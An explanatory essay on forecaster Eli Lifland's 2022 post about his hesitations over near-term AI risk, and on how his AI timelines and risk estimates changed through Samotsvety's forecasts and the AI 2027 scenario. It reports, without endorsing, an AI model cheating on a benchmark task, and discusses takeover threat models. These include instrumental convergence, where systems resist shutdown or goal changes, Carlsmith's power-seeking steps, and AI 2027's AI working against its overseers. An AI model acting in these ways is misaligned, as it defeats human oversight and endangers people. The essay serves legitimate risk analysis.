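# Eli Lifland's 2022 hesitations about near-term AI risk, and how Lifland's forecasts changed afterwards

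## What the 2022 post says

Eli Lifland forecasts when advanced artificial intelligence will arrive and how likely it is to end in disaster. *Reasons I've been hesitant about high levels of near-ish AI risk* lists eleven reasons he doubted that powerful AI was both near and very dangerous, sorted into bad reasons and possibly good ones. He published the essay on the Effective Altruism Forum on 22 July 2022, at 01:32 UTC, according to the forum's *AI risk skepticism* page. He later co-wrote AI 2027, a scenario of very fast AI progress, and has kept publishing dated forecasts, so readers can follow how his doubts changed.

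Members of the effective altruism movement use evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time. Some work on global poverty, some on animal welfare, and a growing share on existential risks, which are events that could wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. Lifland came to the movement through the book *Doing Good Better*, drawn by the chance to save many lives over a career, and went vegan out of concern for animals. *Eli Lifland*, a short biography from the AI safety training programme MATS, lists earlier work on Elicit, an AI research assistant, and Sage, an organisation he cofounded that makes forecasting tools.

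He was also a competitive forecaster, scored on the probabilities he gave to future events. His team, Samotsvety, won the 2020 and 2021 seasons on the platform now called INFER, and Samotsvety's *Team achievements* shows it well ahead of a group of professional forecasters in 2021. His record on AI questions was more ordinary. In his *Personal forecasting retrospective*, from the same summer as the post, Lifland reports coming 70th out of 146 in a 2022 tournament on AI progress, after getting two questions very wrong, as the crowd also did.

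### Timelines and risk level

The post's title refers to both AI timelines and the AI risk level, which are easily confused. AI timelines are forecasts of when AI will reach a stated level of ability. The AI risk level is the probability that advanced AI leads to human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. Someone can expect powerful AI within ten years and still think it will almost certainly go well. The two may still be related, because an early arrival leaves less time to learn how to make the systems safe. In *Forecasting thread*, posted two months later, Lifland (2022) asked other forecasters how their risk estimates would change with the date of arrival. He knew of no earlier survey on this question.

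Forecasters usually sum up a timeline with a single date, but two people with the same view can quote different years if one gives the mode and the other gives the median. The mode is the single most likely year, and the median is the date by which the chance of arrival reaches 50 percent. Suppose someone gives a 20 percent chance that a certain kind of AI arrives in 2030, 10 percent for each of the next three years, and spreads the remaining 50 percent thinly over the decades after that. The mode is 2030, and the median is the end of 2033. In AI forecasts the mode often falls before the median, because arrival cannot come earlier than today but could come very late.

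Lifland calls a reason for hesitation justified if it "should affect my credence in AI risk levels, timelines, etc.", where credence means degree of belief, and unjustified if it should not. He describes this sorting as very tentative and says he could imagine changing his mind about several of the reasons.

### The hesitations Lifland rejected

Six of the eleven fail the test. Most of them concern Lifland's own temperament and circumstances, and he is frank about them.

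Lifland likes debate and playing devil's advocate. He finds it dull to agree with 80,000 Hours, the effective altruist careers organisation that ranked AI risk as the most important problem, and would have more fun building a new contrarian case. He answers that enjoyment isn't evidence, and that because he thinks effective altruists are talented, he should expect their prevailing view to be more accurate than a contrarian one before he looks into either. The second point is weaker than the first because it relies on deferring to a small group that already takes AI risk seriously, and later in the post Lifland has to address the much larger number of capable people outside the group who don't.

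He had always wanted children, and it was hard to accept that AI might be the likeliest reason for them to die young.

Lifland's next hesitation is that effective altruism would narrow into a few similar careers if AI safety, together with the recruiting, grantmaking and research that support it, does far more good in expectation than anything else. He would have preferred a more varied movement, and still felt strongly about the people and animals suffering now. He also worried that a focus on AI seems strange to outsiders and could be badly mistaken. But he points out that effective altruists had argued from the start that some causes do vastly more good than others, so it would be unsurprising for one cause to come out far ahead, even if that feels sad.

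Lifland also has reservations about Eliezer Yudkowsky, the writer and AI theorist whose work did much to start the field of AI safety. He admires Yudkowsky in many ways, but finds his prose drawn out and at times bombastic, and thinks his views on animal suffering are "pretty crazy". Lifland had not read Yudkowsky's best-known series of essays at the time. These reservations don't affect whether the arguments for AI risk are sound.

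Lifland was also suspicious of motives, including his own. He had been interested in machine learning before he encountered effective altruism, so it seemed a little too convenient that AI turned out to be the most important cause. He felt the same way about mathematicians who conclude that the best way to save the world is to do mathematics all day. A 2015 post by Robert Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, listed in the EA Forum index, rebuts a version of this criticism about computer science students. Lifland changed his mind when he noticed that he also distrusted non-experts, because they didn't know enough to be worried, and that the two suspicions together would disqualify everyone. He adds that the people concerned about AI are a healthy mix, from Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher, to the mostly non-expert staff of 80,000 Hours.

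The most substantial reader comment is about this passage. The commenter argued that experts and novices could share a bias because both find AI exciting, and that AI safety also offered novices an interesting career, a lively community and available funding with very little personal sacrifice. Lifland called the main point fair and edited the post to include it, but he disputed some of the rest. He replied that most people who try to enter the field suffer from rejections and strain on their mental health, and that experienced professors from outside the movement could also get funding. To estimate the size of the effect, he guessed that between 25 and 65 percent (an 80 percent interval) of those who work on AI safety for altruistic reasons would probably be working in AI anyway.

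The commenter has the stronger argument. Lifland's defence depended on the two groups having different motives, which would make their agreement meaningful evidence. If the same excitement draws both, their agreement is weaker evidence, and by Lifland's own test that should lower one's credence a little. He added the correction but left the hesitation among the unjustified ones, though it probably belongs with the justified ones.

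The sixth is about winning. Lifland describes himself as competitive and fond of saying "I told you so". Someone who predicts doom never gets to say it, because everyone is dead if the prediction comes true and the predictor looks foolish if it fails. He admires the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Yudkowsky's organisation, for publicly stating short timelines and a high risk level despite this. This is a reason to keep quiet, but it has no bearing on whether the prediction is true. It also applies far more to the risk level than to timelines, because someone who predicts that AI will reach a certain ability by a certain year can be publicly proved right well before any catastrophe.

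### The hesitations Lifland kept open

Lifland labels the other five "potentially justified". He replies to each, but the replies vary a lot in strength, and some address a different question from the one the hesitation raises.

**Nobody can predict this.** Lifland's heading is "We have no idea what we're doing", which he admits is hyperbole. He points to published conversations between MIRI researchers and others in the field, which revealed deep disagreement about how AI will develop and which safety approaches have any promise. He adds that predictions about technology are often too aggressive, and that in twenty years people may find current safety work very misguided, as they now do much of the work of twenty years ago.

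His first reply is that if nobody can forecast AI well, nobody can rule out its arriving soon, and that some past forecasts of technology were too cautious. Ignorance doesn't justify confidence in a distant date, since someone who admits to it should spread probability over early years as well as late ones. The retrospective describes how he and other forecasters badly underestimated progress on two tests of language models. In the comments there, he also cites an earlier analysis of AI forecasts on the prediction site Metaculus, which found weak evidence of the opposite error. So in 2022 it was unclear whether forecasters usually underestimated or overestimated AI progress, which roughly supports his reply.

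The same reply gives much less support for the risk level, because great uncertainty should make a person wary of very high probabilities of doom as well as very low ones. Money and effort spent on a problem nobody understands may also be wasted, even if the problem is enormous. Lifland's answer is to work on understanding it better, with "trying to actually do stuff" as a large part of how one learns. That is reasonable if the attempts produce feedback, but he doesn't argue that they will.

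**Many smart people disagree.** Lifland quotes an essay by the economist Philip Trammell, *But Have They Engaged With The Arguments?*. People who believe something unusual tend to dismiss critics who have not studied the arguments for it. Trammell argues that if many sensible people hear an idea and decide it isn't worth studying, those who believe it should lose some confidence, even if they know more about the subject than the critics do.

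Lifland accepts this as a legitimate concern. He recommends looking for the strongest versions of the opposing view, and mentions two recent efforts, a set of interviews with AI researchers and Lukas Trötzmüller's collection of sceptical opinions from within effective altruism. The collection is dated four days before Lifland's post in the EA Forum index. But at some point, he writes, "you need to take a stand". He argues that anyone who hopes for a large impact must sometimes act on an argument that many reasonable people reject, accepting that it may be badly wrong.

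This is sound as a rule for action, because heavy deference would stop anyone from acting on a disputed argument, including those that later turned out to be correct. But it doesn't answer the hesitation, because Lifland's test was about how much to believe the argument, and the majority is no less likely to be right because deference is inconvenient for ambitious people. A person can lower their probability because of the disagreement and still work on AI, since even a fairly small chance of extinction is worth a lot of effort. How far to lower it depends on how many of the doubters ever heard a decent version of the argument, which Lifland does not examine. Doubters who considered it and moved on provide some evidence against it, but those who never came across it provide very little.

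**The future may not be worth so much.** Longtermism is the view that the effects of present actions on the far future matter enormously. Many longtermists treat extinction as uniquely bad because it would prevent all future generations from existing. But if the future held more suffering than happiness, preventing extinction would be worth much less than they think. Lifland finds it unclear whether the future's expected value is positive, though he would guess that it is, and says he plans to spend more time on the question.

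He correctly notes that this is a difficulty for one brand of longtermism, not for AI in particular, and that it need not be a reason to work on something other than AI. Someone whose main aim is to prevent suffering might work on AI for that reason, and might even end up doing much the same work as everyone else. He could have added that the value of the future affects only how much a catastrophe would matter, not when AI arrives or how likely a catastrophe is. On a strict reading of the test, then, the hesitation belongs in the first list, unless the "etc." in his definition covers it. It also does little to reduce the stakes for people alive now, who would lose their lives whatever the next million years were going to be like.

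**It sounds like a religion.** The claim is that AI is coming soon, and that within our lifetimes we will either enter something close to a utopia or all die, depending on what we do now. In a parable that circulated on the Forum in May 2022, a man announces that God is coming to earth, perhaps in two hundred years but perhaps in twenty, and that people who prepare will have heaven while the rest will have death or hell. Lifland shares the unease but thinks it should not shift anyone's view by much, because many very effective groups, including start-ups, have some features of a cult, and the issue has to be judged on its merits.

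The comparison with start-ups shows that cult-like groups can get a lot done, but it doesn't address the worry about whether they believe true things. His better point is that a story of this shape would attract followers whether or not it was true, so their number and fervour should count for less. The story's shape doesn't affect what computers will be able to do, and someone who reached the conclusion by examining the technical case has little reason to become less confident.

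**Yudkowsky has been wrong before.** Lifland says Yudkowsky has been overconfident about technological timelines in at least some cases, so his specific assessments should perhaps count for a little less. But Yudkowsky also saw the general shape of the problem long before nearly everybody else and has been fairly right about it.

That seems a fair way to divide the credit, and it fits the separation of the two questions, because a poor record on dates is a reason to distrust Yudkowsky's timelines more than his account of what might go wrong. People disagreed at the time about how large the discount should be. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, a Forum post on the subject, drew so much discussion that its writer later published a long list of second thoughts. The first was that the post should either have defended its overall claim about how far to defer to Yudkowsky or have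 dropped it. The hesitation only affects people whose opinion rests on Yudkowsky's authority, and Lifland's closing argument does not depend on it.

### The closing argument

Lifland gives eleven reasons for doubt but concludes that AI is the biggest known existential risk "by a substantial margin". He has come to see the hesitations in his first list as basically unjustified. He sees those in the second as subjects for further research and singles out three: getting clearer about what anyone knows, understanding reasonable people who disagree, and studying the value of the future.

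Lifland makes his positive case in two sentences. He argues that building AI more intelligent than humans is possible in principle and seems fairly likely to happen this century, and that creating such agents would be a very big deal and could turn out very well or very badly. He says this alone makes AI an extremely important technology to pay attention to. To argue that AI is also the largest existential risk, he adds two ideas from the AI safety literature, which he names but doesn't explain.

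The orthogonality thesis is the claim that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal. A system could be far better than people at planning and science and still pursue a goal that is worthless to them. If the thesis is right, high intelligence alone does not guarantee that a machine will discover the right values.

Instrumental convergence is the claim that very different goals call for many of the same intermediate steps. Whether a system's goal is to prove theorems or to maximise a company's profits, it will generally get further if it has more money and computing power, if nobody switches it off, and if nobody changes its goal. A highly capable system whose goal is slightly wrong could therefore come into conflict with humans over resources and control, even if nobody designed it to be hostile.

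Orthogonality is a claim about what is possible, instrumental convergence is a claim about what tends to be useful, and neither gives a probability. Orthogonality allows an intelligent system to have terrible goals, but it does not establish which goals the systems that companies train will have. Instrumental convergence applies most strongly to a system that pursues a fixed aim over a long period, and people disagreed then, as they do now, about how closely real AI would fit that description. People inside the movement had already questioned arguments of this kind. *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* (Lempel, Wiblin and Harris, 2020) is a long interview about them. Lifland does not reopen that debate, and says only that the two ideas "seem sufficient".

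These steps are enough to rank AI as the largest existential risk, but not to show how large the risk is. AI would rank first by a substantial margin if it carried a 5 percent chance of ending civilisation and the next worst danger carried 1 percent, or if the figures were 50 and 10 percent. The post's title refers to "near-ish" risk, but the ranking requires only that superhuman AI arrive at some point this century, so a reader could accept every step and still not expect it until 2090.

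In the post, Lifland examined his own reluctance to believe a case for AI risk that he already found convincing. Most of the reasons he found concerned himself or other believers. He gave no probability of catastrophe and no date, and he made no technical argument against AI risk. He did not claim that current methods will stall, that safe systems will be easy to build, or that people would stop a dangerous one in time. Other sceptics did make arguments of that sort on the Forum, and three months later Katja Grace published a long essay there called *Counterarguments to the basic AI risk case*. The index of sceptical posts lists Lifland's post alongside hers, even though he thought AI was the greatest danger in the world.

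When a reader of the retrospective asked how he had arrived at such late dates, Lifland replied that his median for transformative AI (AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did) had moved earlier, to about 2050. He said this was partly because he had reflected on these hesitations.

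## The numbers behind the post, 2021 to early 2023

Lifland's median of about 2050 was ten years earlier than his 2021 median of 2060. The 2021 figure comes from the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026), a history he and his colleagues compiled of their own forecasts. His 2021 median put him close to Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grantmaking foundation Open Philanthropy. Karnofsky gave transformative AI more than a 10 percent chance of arriving by 2036, about 50 percent by 2060 and about two thirds by 2100.

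Lifland had started from a report by Ajeya Cotra, also of Open Philanthropy, which estimates how much computation it would take to train transformative AI and when someone could afford it. He then moved the date later because he suspected that developers would run short of suitable data and training environments, and to allow for unforeseen obstacles. He also used the rule of thumb that people who expect AI soon are more likely to go into AI safety, so forecasts from inside the field are probably too early. This rule is sensible, but it doesn't indicate how many years to add. It also corrects only for people's opinions, whereas the evidence that changed his view in 2022 was a pair of test scores.

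### The MATH and MMLU forecasts

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher at Berkeley, launched a forecasting contest on the platform Hypermind. Entrants predicted the best score any AI system would reach on four benchmarks, or standard tests, by 30 June of each of the next four years. The first deadline passed three weeks before Lifland published his post.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Forecast for June 2022 | Actual best score |
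|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | Competition mathematics problems | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | Multiple-choice exams at school, college and professional level | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Something Something v2 | Recognising actions in video | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| Adversarial CIFAR-10 | Classifying images altered to fool the system | 70.4% | 66.6% |

Both the MATH and MMLU scores fell outside the forecasters' 90 percent confidence intervals. The MATH forecast missed by much more. The best system had solved 6.9 percent of the problems when the contest began, and the forecasters expected about 52 percent by 2025, but AI made roughly four years of expected progress in one. Steinhardt's 2022 talk, *Has Progress on Math been Surprising?*, was about this result. He had thought the forecasts aggressive when he first saw them, and in *AI forecasting two years in* (2023) he reports that the experts he spoke to had also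 expected slower progress.

Lifland had entered the contest and called his own MATH prediction "quite poor". Hypermind limited how widely entrants could spread their probabilities, but he thought the true score would very likely have been above his 95th percentile even without that limit. The prizes were also small, about $20 per question for the average participant, so some entrants may not have tried very hard. Neither the limit nor the small prizes applied to Samotsvety, Lifland's forecasting team, which Steinhardt had paid around $2,500 for a separate MATH forecast. The score reached in 2022 was at about the 75th percentile of the team's forecast for 2026.

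In his *Personal forecasting retrospective*, Lifland lists a few errors specific to MATH and two that affected both forecasts. He had underestimated how many easy improvements researchers would find once GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, drew them to the subject. He had also paid too little attention to how fast scores usually rise on a new language benchmark. On SuperGLUE, for instance, AI overtook humans in about a year and a half.

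A 2022 score on MATH, a mathematics test, can change a forecast about the 2050s. Nobody can check a forecast for 2060 until decades have passed, so the forecaster has to test the beliefs behind it on nearer questions. Suppose someone thinks AI is equally likely to be on a slow path, on which that score had a 2 percent chance, or a fast path, on which it had a 10 percent chance. After the result, the fast path is five times as likely as the slow one, or about 83 percent likely. If the fast path leads to transformative AI around 2040 and the slow one around 2070, the overall forecast has to move much earlier.

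How far it should move depends on how closely the test is connected with everything else transformative AI requires, and Lifland had no good way to judge that. He described his method as "very brittle", an intuitive adjustment according to how surprised he was, with no clear model of which abilities were still missing. The image test result had fallen short of its forecast. The timing of the MATH result also involved some luck, since the winning score came out on the day of the deadline. A day later it would not have counted for 2022, though it would still have been about three years ahead of the forecast.

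His revisions were about right for this kind of evidence, with the largest on the question closest to the test. His median for an AI winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad moved from 2047 to 2033. He moved his forecast for transformative AI ten years earlier, and now gave it roughly a 20 percent chance by 2036, with a long tail of later dates. He became a little less sceptical that larger versions of GPT would lead to AGI (artificial general intelligence), and a little less trusting of his own scepticism. He also credited the work of Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster whose median for AGI was already 2029 and who later co-wrote AI 2027 with him.

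### Lifland's own risk levels

In the retrospective, Lifland also wrote that he was still working out his views on risk and guessed that he would end up between 20 and 60 percent for "AI doom by 2100". He reached a more precise number by working through *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report by Joseph Carlsmith of Open Philanthropy. He and his Samotsvety teammate Misha Yagudin spent at least two months on the report and its published reviews, writing up their thoughts on each section and then debating them.

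Carlsmith is concerned with AI systems that outperform humans at the tasks that matter for gaining power, make plans and act on them, and understand the world well enough for those plans to work. He breaks the route to disaster into six steps, each of which assumes that the earlier ones have happened, and multiplies their probabilities. He asks about 2070. In *My take on What We Owe the Future* (2022), a review published on 1 September, Lifland extends the deadline to 2100 and gives his own figures:

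1. It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems: 80 percent.
2. There are strong incentives to build and deploy them: 85 percent.
3. It is much harder to build systems that don't seek power in unintended ways than ones that do but still look attractive to deploy: 75 percent.
4. Some deployed systems seek power and cause more than a trillion dollars of damage: 90 percent.
5. This ends with humanity permanently disempowered: 80 percent.
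6. The loss of power amounts to an existential catastrophe: 95 percent.

The product of the six probabilities is just under 35 percent. Lifland first published 40 percent because he multiplied them incorrectly. Only the first step concerns timelines. The product of the other five is about 44 percent, which is his estimate of the risk if someone can build these systems this century.

For the third step, he compared humanity to a child who has to hire an adult to run a company. He thought it very hard to control an agent much more capable than oneself, and saw little in existing safety methods to change his mind. His main hope was that weaker AI systems could help with safety research. On the fifth step, he agreed with Nate Soares of MIRI, who had argued in a review of Carlsmith's report that few systems would be able to do a trillion dollars of damage but not to take over. Lifland still thought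 it possible that a frightening accident would make people act in time.

The book under review was by the philosopher William MacAskill, who put the chance of a misaligned AI takeover this century at about 3 percent. Lifland read him as giving transformative AI only about a 33 percent chance of arriving by 2100, while Lifland himself gave it 80 percent. Dividing 3 by 33 gives MacAskill a takeover risk of about 9 percent if the technology arrives, compared with 44 percent for Lifland. So they disagreed more about what powerful AI would do than about when it would arrive.

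Carlsmith first estimated 5 percent by 2070, and by May 2022 had raised this to more than 10 percent. Lifland was most convinced by the reviews from Soares, who estimated over 77 percent, and Kokotajlo, who estimated 65 percent. Lifland kept his own estimate at 35 percent but said further thought could move it anywhere from 10 to 90 percent, so it is best read as a rough statement that the danger is large.

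Two weeks later, in the thread on how risk depends on timelines, Lifland put his overall chance of existential catastrophe from AI at about 50 percent. He may not have changed his mind, because the question covered every kind of AI catastrophe and had no end date. He gave 65 percent if AGI arrived before 2025, falling gradually to 45 percent if it arrived after 2060. An earlier arrival would leave less time to train researchers and do the technical work. But he also thought that safety would turn out to be fairly easy in a tenth of all cases, and that the date would hardly matter in those cases. On these numbers, someone who moved their AGI forecast from the 2060s to the late 2020s should raise their risk estimate by about 15 percentage points. Lifland's later changes to his AGI forecast are therefore weak evidence about his risk estimate.

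### Samotsvety's forecasts

Lifland had expected "tons of skepticism" when his teammates discussed Carlsmith's report. Instead, almost all of them gave at least a 5 percent chance that power-seeking AI would disempower humanity by 2070, and many gave at least 10 percent. He raised his own estimate somewhat as a result, though he warned against giving generalist forecasters too much weight compared with people who had studied the subject for years.

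On 9 September he published the group's figures (Samotsvety 2022). Eleven members took part, most of whom had joined because of strong records on public forecasting sites. About five had some expertise in AI. To combine their answers, Lifland dropped the highest and the lowest, converted the rest to odds and took the geometric mean. The group gave a 25 percent chance of misaligned AI takeover by 2100 and an 81 percent chance of transformative AI by then, both assuming that no other catastrophe came first. They also gave AGI a 32 percent chance of arriving within twenty years and, if it arrived by 2070, a 38 percent chance of causing an existential catastrophe.

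Members of the group disagreed widely about takeover, with individual answers ranging from 3 to 91.5 percent. Lifland also worried about bias towards effective altruism, so he calculated separate results for the five members who had not been heavily involved in the movement before joining the group. They put takeover at 14 percent, well below the full group, but transformative AI by 2100 at 86 percent, slightly above it. They therefore thought the technology about as likely to arrive this century as the full group did, but less dangerous. Each of these figures rests on three people, though, because the two extreme answers were removed.

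The FTX Foundation, the charity of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, had requested three of the forecasts. Two weeks later its grantmaking programme, the Future Fund, announced an AI worldview prize, which offered $500,000 for any published analysis that moved the fund's probabilities past set thresholds. The fund gave a 15 percent chance of existential catastrophe through loss of control if AGI arrived by 2070, and would pay for a move to 7 or 35 percent. It gave AGI a 20 percent chance by 2043, with thresholds of 10 and 45 percent, and a 60 percent chance by 2100, with one threshold at 30 percent. Lifland had published his post on his hesitations two months before the announcement. The fund collapsed with FTX in November, and Open Philanthropy (2023) ran a smaller $225,000 contest in its place. Lifland and Samotsvety spent a month or two on a risk forecast for the competition. They had not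 finished it when he described the work to Ozzie Gooen, a forecasting researcher, in an interview that the Forum's *Samotsvety Forecasting* page dates to 1 February 2023.

### A sceptic in the same group

One of the eleven was Nuño Sempere, who had founded Samotsvety with Lifland and Yagudin. In *My highly personal skepticism braindump on existential risk from artificial intelligence* (January 2023), Sempere put the chance that advanced power-seeking AI would be feasible by 2070 at around 40 percent, and the chance of doom at around 10 percent. He still thought the risk was important, but he objected to people who treated disaster as nearly certain, and he considered estimates of 70 or 80 percent within our lifetimes incorrect. This criticism applies more to Soares and Kokotajlo than to Lifland.

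Much of the essay is about how arguments reach people. Sempere writes that a small and clever community had spent years building the case that AI is dangerous, and that nobody had put the same effort into the case against. He quotes a discussion among Samotsvety members in which one member compares this with Christian apologetics. Someone who finds the argument absurd on first hearing moves on, so the best objections never get written, and a fair-minded reader who weighs what exists will find the believers' case stronger. This is a sharper version of the Trammell argument that Lifland had quoted in July. Sempere also distrusted the social pressure he had seen around AI safety in the San Francisco Bay Area, since taking people away from their normal surroundings makes them more receptive to false ideas as well as true ones.

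He had a separate objection to long chains of reasoning. The early arguments about AI were about an idealised reasoning machine, and he was unsure which of them applied to systems built by deep learning, the method behind modern AI. If each concept is slightly wrong, a chain of individually plausible steps can lead to a false conclusion. Soares had argued that multiplying many steps, as Carlsmith does, produces estimates that are too low. Sempere replied that the estimates might be low because several things really do have to go wrong, and that both explanations deserve some weight. This seems right, and it means that choosing a different number of steps can't settle whether the estimates are too low.

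Sempere's points affect how much weight Samotsvety's forecasts deserve. In their favour, the group had mostly recruited people for accuracy and sensible comments, without asking what they thought about AI, and Lifland's surprise at their answers suggests that he had not picked them to agree with him. But some had joined through social connections, which he admits tilted the group towards effective altruism. Most had also read or skimmed the same report, and they had discussed it over several weekly meetings. Its author first gave 5 percent and later more than 10, and the forecasters mostly gave at least 5 or 10 percent themselves, so part of their agreement may come from the report. They had already been badly wrong together about AI in the MATH forecast, although that time they were too cautious. Their takeover figure is better evidence than Lifland's opinion alone, but much weaker evidence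 than eleven separate investigations would be.

Forecasters outside Samotsvety gave much lower estimates. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022, asked for the chance that AI would kill more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period by 2100. A reader's comment on *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* compares the tournament's figure of 2.13 percent with Samotsvety's 25 percent. Samotsvety's question was about AI taking power, which could in principle happen without many deaths. But Lifland thought more than 90 percent of takeovers would cause extinction or something as bad, so on his view the different definitions explain little of the gap. Open Philanthropy called the tournament's results the best recent challenge to its views on AI. Lifland had said in September that he would trust a combined forecast from superforecasters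 (people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments) only a little less than Samotsvety's, so by his own ranking a low figure from them deserved serious consideration.

In the Gooen interview, Lifland recalled giving 30 percent to a misalignment catastrophe by 2070 in his review of Carlsmith's report, and 35 to 40 percent to an existential catastrophe from AI of any kind. He said he might now give 35 or 40 percent to misalignment alone. He was tentatively pessimistic about interpretability, the attempt to work out what happens inside a neural network, and had more hope for provoking failures in existing systems and using AI to help fix them. He agreed with Gooen that estimates of 10 percent and 90 percent would lead to many of the same decisions. He thought Carlsmith's report was valuable mostly because it gave other people something to build on, and he wasn't sure the field could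 yet usefully put probabilities on particular kinds of catastrophe.

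## From a median of 2038 to AI 2027, 2024 to April 2025

In January 2024, in a survey for a workshop on AI scenarios, Lifland reported a median of 2038 for AGI. His July 2022 figure of 2050 was for transformative AI, so the two dates are not strictly comparable. He then moved his AGI median earlier three times, to 2035 in mid-2024, 2032 in December 2024 and 2031 in April 2025.

In the AI Futures Project's history of its forecasts, Lifland writes that he has forgotten exactly why he arrived at 2038. He guesses it was because AI had progressed faster than he expected, with GPT-4 as an example, and because he had thought more about a revision Ajeya Cotra made to her own forecast. He has also forgotten why he moved to 2035, but thinks it was at least partly because he was spending a lot of time around people with shorter timelines. By then he was working with Daniel Kokotajlo, whose median had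 been 2027 since late 2022.

The move to 2035 deserves some suspicion, because Lifland had once discounted short timelines from people in AI safety, and Sempere had warned about social pressure in the field. Lifland's colleagues, including Kokotajlo, who had worked at OpenAI, may well have had good arguments. But Lifland kept no record of what persuaded him, so nobody can tell how much of the change came from evidence.

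The reasons for the last two moves are clearer. By December 2024 Lifland was building a forecasting model, and its early versions gave earlier dates than he had expected. AI systems had also scored higher than he would have guessed on RE-Bench, a test of AI research engineering. He moved his median to 2031 when both versions of the finished model again gave early dates.

The same work moved Kokotajlo's forecast the other way. In February 2025 he changed his median from 2027 to 2028, mainly because of an argument by Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic, a Harvard researcher.

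### AI 2027

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes a fictional American company, OpenBrain, that automates its coding and then its research during 2027. By the end of the year it has superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best humans at every cognitive task. In October, a committee of company and government officials has to decide whether to slow down because there are signs that OpenBrain's best AI is working against them. In the "race" ending, they carry on, and AI kills almost everyone in 2030. In the "slowdown" ending, they stop to fix the problem, and humans survive.

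The five authors published the scenario on 3 April 2025. Kokotajlo led the project. Thomas Larsen had founded the Center for AI Policy, Romeo Dean was a Harvard student who worked on computing and security, and the blogger Scott Alexander rewrote the drafts to make them more engaging. Lifland wrote the first draft in early 2024, with some help from Kokotajlo, and later specialised in forecasting timelines and takeoff, the period between automated coding and superintelligence. The team also drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people act out how events might unfold, and on comments from more than 100 readers.

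Lifland described how the team worked in *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, an interview that the AI safety podcast AXRP released in August 2026 but recorded some time earlier. The year 2027 was Kokotajlo's median when the project began. The team finished the timelines models late, and moving the story to 2028 or 2029 would have required extensive rewriting. The scenario's dates therefore did not come from the models, which the team used mostly to explain its reasoning.

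### Superhuman Coder and TED-AI

The models forecast a milestone that *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) calls a Superhuman Coder (SC). An AI company has one when it could use 5 percent of its computing power to run thirty times as many AI agents as it has human research engineers, with each agent completing coding tasks thirty times faster than the company's best engineer. The agents must be able to do any coding that AI research involves, but they don't have to decide which research is worth doing.

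Lifland's AGI dates refer to a more demanding milestone, Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), meaning AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. He forecast automated coding first because he expected it to speed up AI research, which could then lead to the other capabilities fairly quickly.

### Extending the time-horizon trend

The simpler model starts from measurements by METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do. METR measures a task's length by how long it takes a skilled human, and an AI's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a given success rate. In early 2025 the longest published horizon at an 80 percent success rate was 15 minutes, for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The model estimates how long the horizon must be for a Superhuman Coder and how quickly AI systems will reach that length.

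METR had found that time horizons doubled about every 7 months between 2019 and 2025, but about every 3.5 months from 2024 onward. Lifland and Jurkovic settled on 4.5 months, with an 80 percent interval from 2.5 to 9. A constant doubling time is a straight line on a logarithmic graph, which the AI Futures Project's *Beyond The Last Horizon* defends as a good starting point for a forecast. But Lifland gave only a 45 percent chance that the doubling time would stay constant. He gave another 45 percent to superexponential growth, in which each doubling takes 10 percent less time than the one before, and the remaining 10 percent to a slowdown.

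Suppose an AI can do 1-hour tasks and needs to do 167-hour tasks, about a month of full-time work. That takes about 7.4 doublings. At 4.5 months each, the doublings take about 33 months, but if each is 10 percent shorter than the last, they take about 24.

The difference grows with the length of task required, and Lifland required very long tasks. He thought an AI that could reliably do six-month projects in a real company would probably be enough. But METR's tasks are tidier than real work, and the people whose times set the human baseline were often new to the code, so he raised the requirement on METR's scale to 10 years, with an interval from one month to 1,200 years. Going from 15 minutes to 10 working years takes about 16 doublings, which would take roughly six years at a constant rate and three at the accelerating one.

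Under the accelerating assumption, the required time horizon hardly affects the arrival date. The doubling times shrink so fast that infinitely many fit into 45 months, so the time horizon becomes infinite around the end of 2028. An AI would reach a one-month horizon after about 28 months and a 1,200-year horizon after about 41. If the doubling time stayed constant, those two targets would be more than five years apart.

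The case for acceleration is that long tasks require similar skills. Someone who can plan a hundred-year project, notice mistakes and change course needs few new skills for a five-hundred-year one, whereas going from one-minute to five-minute tasks may require many. In the AXRP interview, Lifland added that an AI better than humans at everything should have an infinite time horizon, which a constant doubling time never produces. His own 2025 forecast was more cautious about this. METR scores an AI on whether it completes a task, and an AI could beat every human while still failing more often as tasks get longer.

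The host, Daniel Filan, who worked at METR at the time, asked whether someone with different intuitions could just as justifiably fit the same data and put the infinite horizon in 2045. Lifland largely agreed. He said he and his colleagues had chosen the 10 percent figure crudely, because it seemed roughly reasonable, and had not allowed for uncertainty about it. He thought forecasts would depend on intuition until people agreed on which trend to extrapolate and what level of that trend would count as automated coding. This is a serious concession, because the 10 percent figure has little evidence behind it but a large effect on the date.

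Lifland and Jurkovic then made three adjustments to the model. They added about four months for making the AI fast and cheap enough, and subtracted about one month because companies have better systems internally than they release. They also assumed that AI would increasingly speed up AI research, an effect Lifland later found they had overstated. They ran the calculation many times with inputs drawn from their ranges, and Lifland's median forecast for a Superhuman Coder was August 2027.

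### Benchmarks and gaps

Lifland put more weight on the second model, which is based on what an AI that excels at a test would still be unable to do at work. RE-Bench sets realistic problems in AI research engineering, such as making a program run faster, and scores how good the solution is. Lifland and Jurkovic used five of its seven tasks. They dropped one because an AI could easily succeed by luck and another because Claude 3.7 Sonnet reliably cheated on it.

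The median human scored 0.12 after two hours and 0.66 after eight. The best AI scored about 0.6, although it could make several attempts and keep the best. Lifland and Jurkovic defined saturation as a score of 1.5, roughly what they thought the best human would average. Fitting an S-shaped curve to past scores put saturation in 2026, but Lifland's 80 percent interval ran from September 2025 to January 2031.

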